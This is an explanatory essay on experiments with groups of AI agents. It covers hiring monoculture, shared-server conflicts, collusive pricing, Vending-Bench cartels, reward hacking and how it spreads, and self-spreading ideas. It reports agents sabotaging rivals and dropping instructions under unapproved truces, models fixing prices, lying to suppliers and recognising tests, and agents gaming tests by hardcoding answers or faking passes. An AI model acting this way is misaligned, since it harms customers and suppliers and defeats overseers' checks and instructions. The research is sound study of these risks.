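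The ratio's maximum depends on the failure rates. If three employers each reject 10% of applicants, *H* can reach 100. If they each reject 90%, it cannot exceed 1.23, although sharing an algorithm would still raise the proportion of applicants with no offer from 73% to 90%. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the systems have anything in common. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that every employer may justifiably reject people who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam. If such people made up half of the applicants to three independent law firms, and each firm rejected only them, *H* would again be 4.

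The ratio can rise even when the systems aren't identical. In the paper's experiments, shared training data reliably increased it, while a shared foundation model had mixed effects. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way shared data can do this. If three employers train separate models on the same 1,000 records, a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population has a 37% chance of being absent from those records. All three models may then reject the group's qualified members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. If each employer collected its own 1,000 records instead, the chance that all three sets lacked the group would be 5%.

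### Who gains and who loses when jobs are scarce

The comparison of 12.5% with 50% tacitly assumes that more people are hired when employers decide independently. If three independent employers each accept half of their applicants, 87.5% of applicants get an offer, against 50% when the employers share an algorithm. But the 87.5% can't all start work unless there are more jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection to the view that monoculture shuts more people out.

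Suppose there are jobs for exactly half of the applicants. To avoid hiring too many, independent employers would each have to reject about 79% of them. *H* would be 1 for these employers and 4 for employers sharing an algorithm, but half the applicants would be out of work in both cases.

Monoculture does change who gets hired. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with many firms, where applicants have their own preferences among employers and firms can only estimate each applicant's quality imprecisely. When every firm makes its own estimate, an applicant needs only one high enough score to be hired. Good applicants are very likely to get one somewhere, and as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor. This holds only if extreme errors are rare enough. If they are common, a weak applicant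 can get a very high score somewhere by luck, and Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring then becomes close to random.

When all the firms share one estimate, some good applicants are rejected by every firm and some weaker ones are hired. But anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them, so in the model everyone who finds a job under monoculture gets their first choice of employer. Average satisfaction among applicants is therefore higher, while the firms are worse off. For some good applicants, monoculture raises the chance of getting their favourite job but lowers the chance of getting any job, so whether they prefer it depends on how much risk they will accept. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can afford to send off many applications, because every firm uses the same score.

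This defence of monoculture works only where rejecting one person frees up a place or money for another. When the twenty insurers rejected a hospital group's claims because of a redesigned form, no other hospital received the money. Likewise, when a bank with plenty to lend turns down a good borrower, nobody else gets a loan as a result. In such cases a shared error does increase the number of people who lose out, and the original comparison of 12.5% with 50% applies.

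Hedden and Raghavan make two further replies to critics of monoculture. First, they argue that the alternative to a shared algorithm is rarely a set of independent judgements, because human recruiters share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates. Second, a single algorithm can combine several sources of information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimate produced the best hires. Firms relying on their own estimates came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. But someone has to pay for all the separate estimates, and averaging them will add little if they come from similar models. All the firms would also depend on the combined service staying up.

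Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that monoculture discourages experiment. Suppose graduates of a new training course are the best available, but there is a 20% chance that the first few do badly through bad luck and employers who see their record stop hiring them. If all employers learn from the same record, there is a 20% chance that nobody ever discovers how good the graduates are, but if five employers keep separate records, the chance that all five give up is about one in 3,000. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, separate groups were also better at discovering which option was best. A shared algorithm could avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain candidates, but each employer would rather someone else took the risk.

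## Experiments in which agents cooperate, compete and get in each other's way

Theory often allows several stable outcomes for a group of AI agents without determining which one they will reach. Experiments can show which one particular models reach on particular tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a wide-ranging set of experiments in which groups of agents wrote software together, fought over a server, pooled evidence and set prices. Every agent ran on one of Anthropic's own Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the oldest, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were newer, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 belonged to a more capable line.

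### Writing software together

Agents work as a team most easily when they don't depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. The team running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents running on the same model but working alone, each on an assigned section of code, found 21.

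Those totals overstate the team's advantage. The team generated about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the solitary agents had not been told to look. Within the assigned sections, the team found about five flaws per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the solitary agents about three, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. However, each method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 appeared on both lists, because the team chose where to search, built its own tools and specialised.

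If one of those agents overlooks a flaw, nobody else's work suffers. But the parts of a program have to fit together. In the next experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent wrote code on its own machine and then submitted it as a "pull request", a proposal to merge changes into the shared version. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, their requests conflict and someone has to reconcile them.

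Anthropic measured the fraction of requests that the teams merged and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's "code sharing" score is the average proportion of code written by other agents in the files it worked on, with more weight on the files to which it contributed most. An agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another would score 0.32, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that worked only on its own files would score zero.

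The oldest models coordinated badly. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents 980, but both merged few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged fraction also fell steeply as these teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared code.

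A high merge rate alone could therefore mean that agents have learned either to work together or to avoid each other. Neither measure is much use for judging the product. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning roles, or putting one agent in charge as chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination would not fix.

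### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in the game-building experiment shared a goal. To study conflict, Anthropic told three instances of one model to each translate the same program into a different programming language. The program ran on a server that all three could control, and at first no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. It based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, but doesn't say how often this happens.

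All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, by shutting down rival programs, blocking accounts and disguising their own software so that the others would leave it alone. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking the others out might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

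Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no settlement within the four-hour limit. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, with dozens in the second group. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

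The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent first won by force and only later undid the damage and agreed to a truce. If a company's service had gone down in the meantime, the truce would do little to make up for the outage. Anthropic concludes that willingness to settle is separate from skill, since a more skilful agent can also lock its rivals out faster.

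A truce could also have drawbacks for the people who gave the instructions. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The two losing agents conceded gracefully, which ended the fight, but they had dropped their instructions under an agreement that no human had approved.

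Giving only one agent permission to change the server could easily have prevented the conflict. But someone would have had to know that all three agents were coming, and the experiment tested what happens when nobody does. The agents were also copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether three different models would have been quicker to suspect each other or slower to end the conflict.

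### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

Some of the hostility arose because agents guessed wrongly about what the others were doing. Anthropic also tested how well agents judge what others tell them. In one test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and knew only what four scouts reported. The scouts followed a script, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

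As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, and the models' ranking was the same across four scenarios. But this liar was fairly easy to catch. One that lied only about things nobody else could see would never have contradicted anyone, and several liars could have backed one another up.

The other test, which psychologists call a hidden-profile task, required agents to take seriously information that only one of them had. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know three advantages of the first flat. The second has four equally important advantages, but each agent knows about a different one. Each agent therefore knows three points for the first flat and one for the second, although their combined knowledge shows that the second is better. They will choose it only if they mention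 what they alone know and believe what the others add.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind per model, on choices such as hiring, investment and buying property. Groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the models could reason from the facts, but the groups that chose wrongly had failed to bring them out in discussion. Human groups fail in a similar way when members don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

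Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would help them deal with liars but make them worse at listening to a single agent that has seen evidence the others haven't. That is true if they become more sceptical of everyone, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can apparently get better at telling when to be sceptical. These results give users of the other models a reason to be wary of a committee of agents when one agent could read all the evidence itself.

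### Why copies make the same choice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one partly at random. Copies of a model that have received the same text have the same probabilities, so their outputs differ only by chance. If one answer is far more likely than the rest, most copies will give it, even when there are many alternatives. Copies become less alike as they accumulate different experiences, so they should be most alike when they have just started.

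In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents, which all started at the same moment, named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

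Agents' tendency to make the same choice is harmless when two stories end up with the same title, but it does more harm when the agents' payoffs depend on one another. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. All of them settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. This result casts doubt on the hope that near-copies will cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. Similar agents are more likely to make the same choice, but they may all choose to betray one another.

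In another experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. Without any other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Frequent requests are a reasonable tactic for a single agent because they put it first in line when a place opens up, but when every agent sends them, none gains an advantage and the system is overloaded.

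This case is only limited evidence that the agents flooded the queue because they were copies of the same model. People do much the same when concert tickets go on sale, and a mixed group of selfish agents might have done so too. Testing whether sameness was the cause would require replacing some of the copies with other models and seeing whether the number of requests fell. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but thinks its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

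Giving copies the same task at the same time also makes them behave as similarly as possible. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to resemble each other more than people do.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

One worry about financial markets is that everyone will make the same bet. Traders herd when they set aside their own information and copy others. In *Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a task that earlier researchers had used with human traders. The traders take turns. Each gets a private, unreliable hint about an asset's value, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or stay out.

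The models relied mainly on their own hints and herded less than people had, which Hansen and Lee think could mean fewer price bubbles. But when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in situations where following others was the best strategy.

AI traders that herd less may still make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose nine traders each have an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. If each follows its own hint, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If the other eight copy the first trader, all nine will be wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose the traders are nine instances of one model, all reading the same company report, and the model interprets such reports correctly 70% of the time. If every instance interprets the report the same way, all nine will again be wrong 30% of the time, even though none has copied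 another.

The laboratory task gives each trader a separate hint, so it tests imitation well but cannot detect this other problem. The Federal Reserve's finding and Anthropic's could therefore both be right. AI agents may imitate others less than people do and still make the same choices as one another.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing is the most heavily studied kind of interaction between AI agents, and researchers have compared copies of the same model with mixed groups. The early work used copies. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices repeatedly and told them to maximise long-run profit. Agents running on GPT-4, now a very old model, quickly reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Seemingly innocuous changes in the wording of the instructions greatly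 affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly for fear of a price war, and further tests supported this.

Anthropic's newer experiment used between three and eight sellers with the same wholesale cost. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they watched a public list and matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Matching is weaker evidence than an agreement, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete hard. How far the price stays above cost is a better indication of whether they are colluding.

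Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured that directly and also mixed the models. Four sellers with a unit cost of 1 set prices for 200 rounds. They could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. If each seller did the best it could in a single round, all would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they acted as one monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. The temptation to cheat is considerable: a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Lee's index of collusion compares average profit with these two benchmarks:

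Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The table gives the average over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs, along with the number of runs in which prices had settled.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
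| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Despite the negative score for four GPT sellers, customers fared badly in 14 of the 20 runs. Prices drifted far above even the monopoly level, so many customers bought nothing and the sellers earned less than they could have. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices.

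Copies of Gemini behaved similarly. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, which left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement. DeepSeek and GPT sellers varied much more in their opening prices, so only some models strongly tend to make the same first move.

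Mixing the models did not reliably bring prices down. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets of copies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market of two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit than a market of four Gemini or four Claude sellers. The market with one seller of each kind looks much more competitive than the average market of copies, and Lee counts the difference as significant, but the paper tests seven mixtures. A standard correction for that many comparisons raises the chance of seeing such a difference by luck from about 2% to 12%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, also found no reliable benefit from mixing in a game where two sellers choose quantities. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded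 about as much as pairs of copies.

The high prices in Lee's markets don't quite fit the textbook account, in which sellers refrain from undercutting because they expect retaliation. Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds, but after only about a fifth later on. Once they had settled on a price, they reacted less, and a less passive rival could take advantage. In mixed markets DeepSeek sellers made the most money, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices up but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which priced a little below it. A regulator that targeted the seller raising the price would therefore miss the one that gained most.

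Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned off or down to the minimum, so these rankings may not apply to stronger models, or even to the same model in different software. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and most conventional learning programs end up charging little more than cost. Language-model agents that saw the full record of their rivals' prices and chose a price every round could keep prices well above that level. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and acted only once every 25 rounds, setting probabilities from which software drew the price for each round. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level.

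The second arrangement also costs less, because it calls the model less often. A shop that adopted it to save money might unintentionally make its market more competitive. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices high. They avoid the word "collusion" because its legal meaning usually involves an agreement.

### Cartels among vending machines

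Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, is closer to running a business than pricing games are, where each agent only chooses a number per round. Each model manages a simulated vending machine at the same location as its competitors. Over a simulated year, it has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, deal with complaints and set prices. The score is the bank balance at the end, and in the single-machine version the model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise it.

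Claude models repeatedly formed cartels in this test. Futurism reported in February that Opus 4.6 had fixed prices with its competitors. Opus 4.8 still did so but less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The trend reversed with Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

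The next Opus model, Opus 5, proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. It noted that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals.

In September the collusion disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in four arena games and rejected it every time. Its two rivals did not collude either. Opus 5 had faced different rivals, which could explain part of the difference, since a cartel needs a willing partner. But Opus 5.5 rejected its own ideas for collusion, so the model itself has probably changed too, most likely because it was trained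 differently.

If so, the change was narrow, because Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it took the prices it had been paying, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had caught lying to suppliers, although GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from the same generation, had never done so. A newer model can therefore behave better towards competitors and worse towards suppliers, so one good result in the arena is weak evidence about the rest of its conduct.

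A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 realised in November that it was running a simulated vending machine in the single-player version of the benchmark. It recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation calculated sales. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it thought customer complaints were exam questions. It ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

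Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, because the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Recognizing the test could bias the results in either direction, since a model has less reason to treat customers well if it thinks they are imaginary, and more reason to avoid a cartel if it expects an examiner to read its emails.

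## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread between agents

Agents that write software usually have to pass automatic tests. Some pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents in a team read one another's code, so one agent's cheat can serve as an example to the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. About 80% ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and main comparisons in advance. Vaid also has a stake in a start-up that simulates companies with many agents.

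Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, and one test expects four for "banana". A correct program returns three and fails that test. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could stay honest by handing in a correct program, even though the wrong test would reject it, or by pointing out the mistake in the test. A cheating agent might add a line that returns four whenever the word is "banana".

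### Where the first cheats came from

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's submissions from the previous round, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 133 of 408 agents (33%) still cheated.

A follow-up experiment traced this cheating, which Vaid calls spontaneous, to a sentence in the instructions given to teams. The sentence told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty file and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The first cheats therefore came from the wording, not from being in a team. They were not an emergent failure, because testing one agent with the same instructions would have revealed the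 problem. The result is still a warning to anyone who writes instructions for agents, because the sentence was a true and ordinary description of how the system worked.

### One accepted cheat is usually enough

Interaction did increase cheating once a cheat appeared in the shared file. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a single accepted cheat, cheating rose from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

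An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works, and it may also look like permission to cheat. Vaid tested these explanations for why cheating spreads by removing parts of the file and the instructions. The table combines results from three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agents had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no sentence about acceptance | 6% |
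| A cheat with no label and no sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", but no sentence | 81% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the sentence | 88% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", plus the sentence | 96% |

Most of the increase in the table comes from seeing the cheat at all, though Vaid stresses the role of permission and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 meant the model had been told it could cheat, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little support for the role of permission.

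Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by another agent (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenter (11 of 84). Perhaps code from a copy of the same model looks more natural to an agent. Testing that would require cheats from several different models.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating when they could still read it. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw each cheat along with the reviewer's verdict, and 34% of them still cheated.

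Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks to test how far cheating would spread when each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one cheated 2% of the time. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating grew from 11% to 30% of agents over the next three rounds.

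In the first of those rounds, about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, but no more than six per network could see the planted cheat, so most of the early cheaters must have had a reason other than copying it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest attempts fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty file. The gap between 44% and 2% also probably overstates the neighbours' influence, because an agent is more likely to have a cheating neighbour on a problem that tempts everyone.

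On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheaters. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. On that problem, cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common. This fits the theory that overlapping contacts slow the spread, but there were too few networks to be confident.

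Warnings from honest agents could limit the spread. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. Among warned agents, 82% still cheated if the shared file already showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. A note placed above an honest agent's code in the shared file had almost no effect.

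Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread among capable agents.

### Why another study ranks the models differently

Earlier Claude models did much worse in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Meta. The researchers trained small open models until they cheated, then showed those models' code to models that had not had this training. The cheats interfered with the testing software. One ended the program before it could record a failure, and another added a configuration file that reported failures as passes.

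The table shows how often some of the models used a cheat after seeing ten programs from the source that favoured configuration files. The first column covers single attempts, and the second covers only tasks where the agent failed its first attempt and could try again after seeing the error messages.

| Model | First attempt | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% |
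| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

The first-attempt results nearly reverse Vaid's ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the two studies tested different models from each company, and the Opus models may simply have improved from one version to the next. Hu and colleagues also counted only three specific ways of manipulating the testing software, which exclude the typical cheat in Vaid's experiments, code that returns four for "banana". And Vaid's agents could run the tests before submitting, so their situation was closer to the second column, where GPT-5.5 also cheated. A company choosing a model can't rely on either ranking unless its own agents work under similar conditions.

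Honest work also had a better chance in the Meta experiments, because correct code could pass. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for spread that resembles the cascade condition *kp* > 1. Suppose each agent reads *k* passing programs from the previous agent. Let *θ* be the chance that it adopts the cheat when exactly one of them contains it, and *u* the chance that it writes a passing program when none does. A rare cheat becomes more common if

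*kθ*/*u* > 1

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and 1.67 for one that succeeds 30% of the time. Agents that succeed write honest programs that displace the cheat, so the same agents may be safe on easy tasks but unsafe on hard ones. On hard tasks, one cheat became more common as it passed along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even after the original cheater had left. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

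Hiding a cheating model's code from other models would not always stop cheating from spreading. When a cheating model wrote only the plan and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the program, Sonnet cheated on about 13% of problems, more than when it saw the cheating code directly. It never cheated when the planner was honest.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

A cheat spreads because it helps an agent finish its task. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead studied ideas that distract agents from their tasks and spread by persuading each agent to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite messages over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. They then gave a message to one agent in a team of six assigned to write software, and checked whether the other agents' final notes promoted its idea.

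Harmless causes, such as a love of whales, spread among agents on most of the models. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Resistance depended on the message as well as the model. In another set-up, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to messages that asked for a specific action.

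That second set-up was a chain of meetings. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of it except what they had written in their files. Some ideas survived ten meetings, though many became vaguer and more agreeable. Agents with no task or defined role were the easiest to persuade. Agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of ideas spreading very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

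Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. The warning worked even against messages that the researchers had evolved to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the idea. Anderson takes this as evidence that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that it may also show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in practice. In a real incident this year, OpenAI agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue an attack, though nobody had designed a message to persuade them.

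The results probably differ from Vaid's because the agents had to resist different things. A request to drop its work and recruit others is easy for an agent to recognise from a general description. In Vaid's case, the cheat was part of another agent's working code, and agents copied it although their instructions already forbade it. Repeating the instructions may not help. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents playing three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

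### How a thousand agents can agree on nothing in particular

Agents may also adopt a choice just because most of the group has made it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, using up to 1,000 agents that chose between two meaningless options, such as the letters "k" and "z". Half the agents started with each option. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

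Models tend to prefer some names to others, so the researchers kept swapping the names at random. Any agreement therefore came from following the group, not from a shared preference like the one that leads copies to independently give their stories the same title.

Let *m* be the share of agents backing the first option minus the share backing the second. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

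*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve and *β*, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group backs an option, *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. With *β* = 3, it does so about 77% of the time, and the lead grows. To reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, *β* must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

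For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, which set a maximum group size for reaching agreement of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured directly in only one run. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and more capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so current models may have higher limits.

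*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues instead that the limits arise because models judge proportions less well in long lists, and that nothing about group opinion itself prevents agreement. De Marzo and colleagues had checked for this and found no major difference in how models performed on simple counting tasks as lists grew. If the paper is right, replacing the list with a tally could let much larger groups agree.

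The experiment had no correct answer and no reward for agreeing. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that it shows only a basic ingredient of cooperation (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The result also shows that near-unanimous support among agents can be weak evidence for a choice, since they can reach it with no reason to prefer either option. It doesn't show whether agents would follow a majority into an obvious mistake.

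### Does team structure multiply errors?

Ordinary errors can also spread between agents. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) passed work from a planner to an executor, then a specialist, then a validator, all four running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Contaminated information that the experimenters gave the planner reached the final output in 75% of runs, despite the validator. An automatic check at every handover reduced that to zero.

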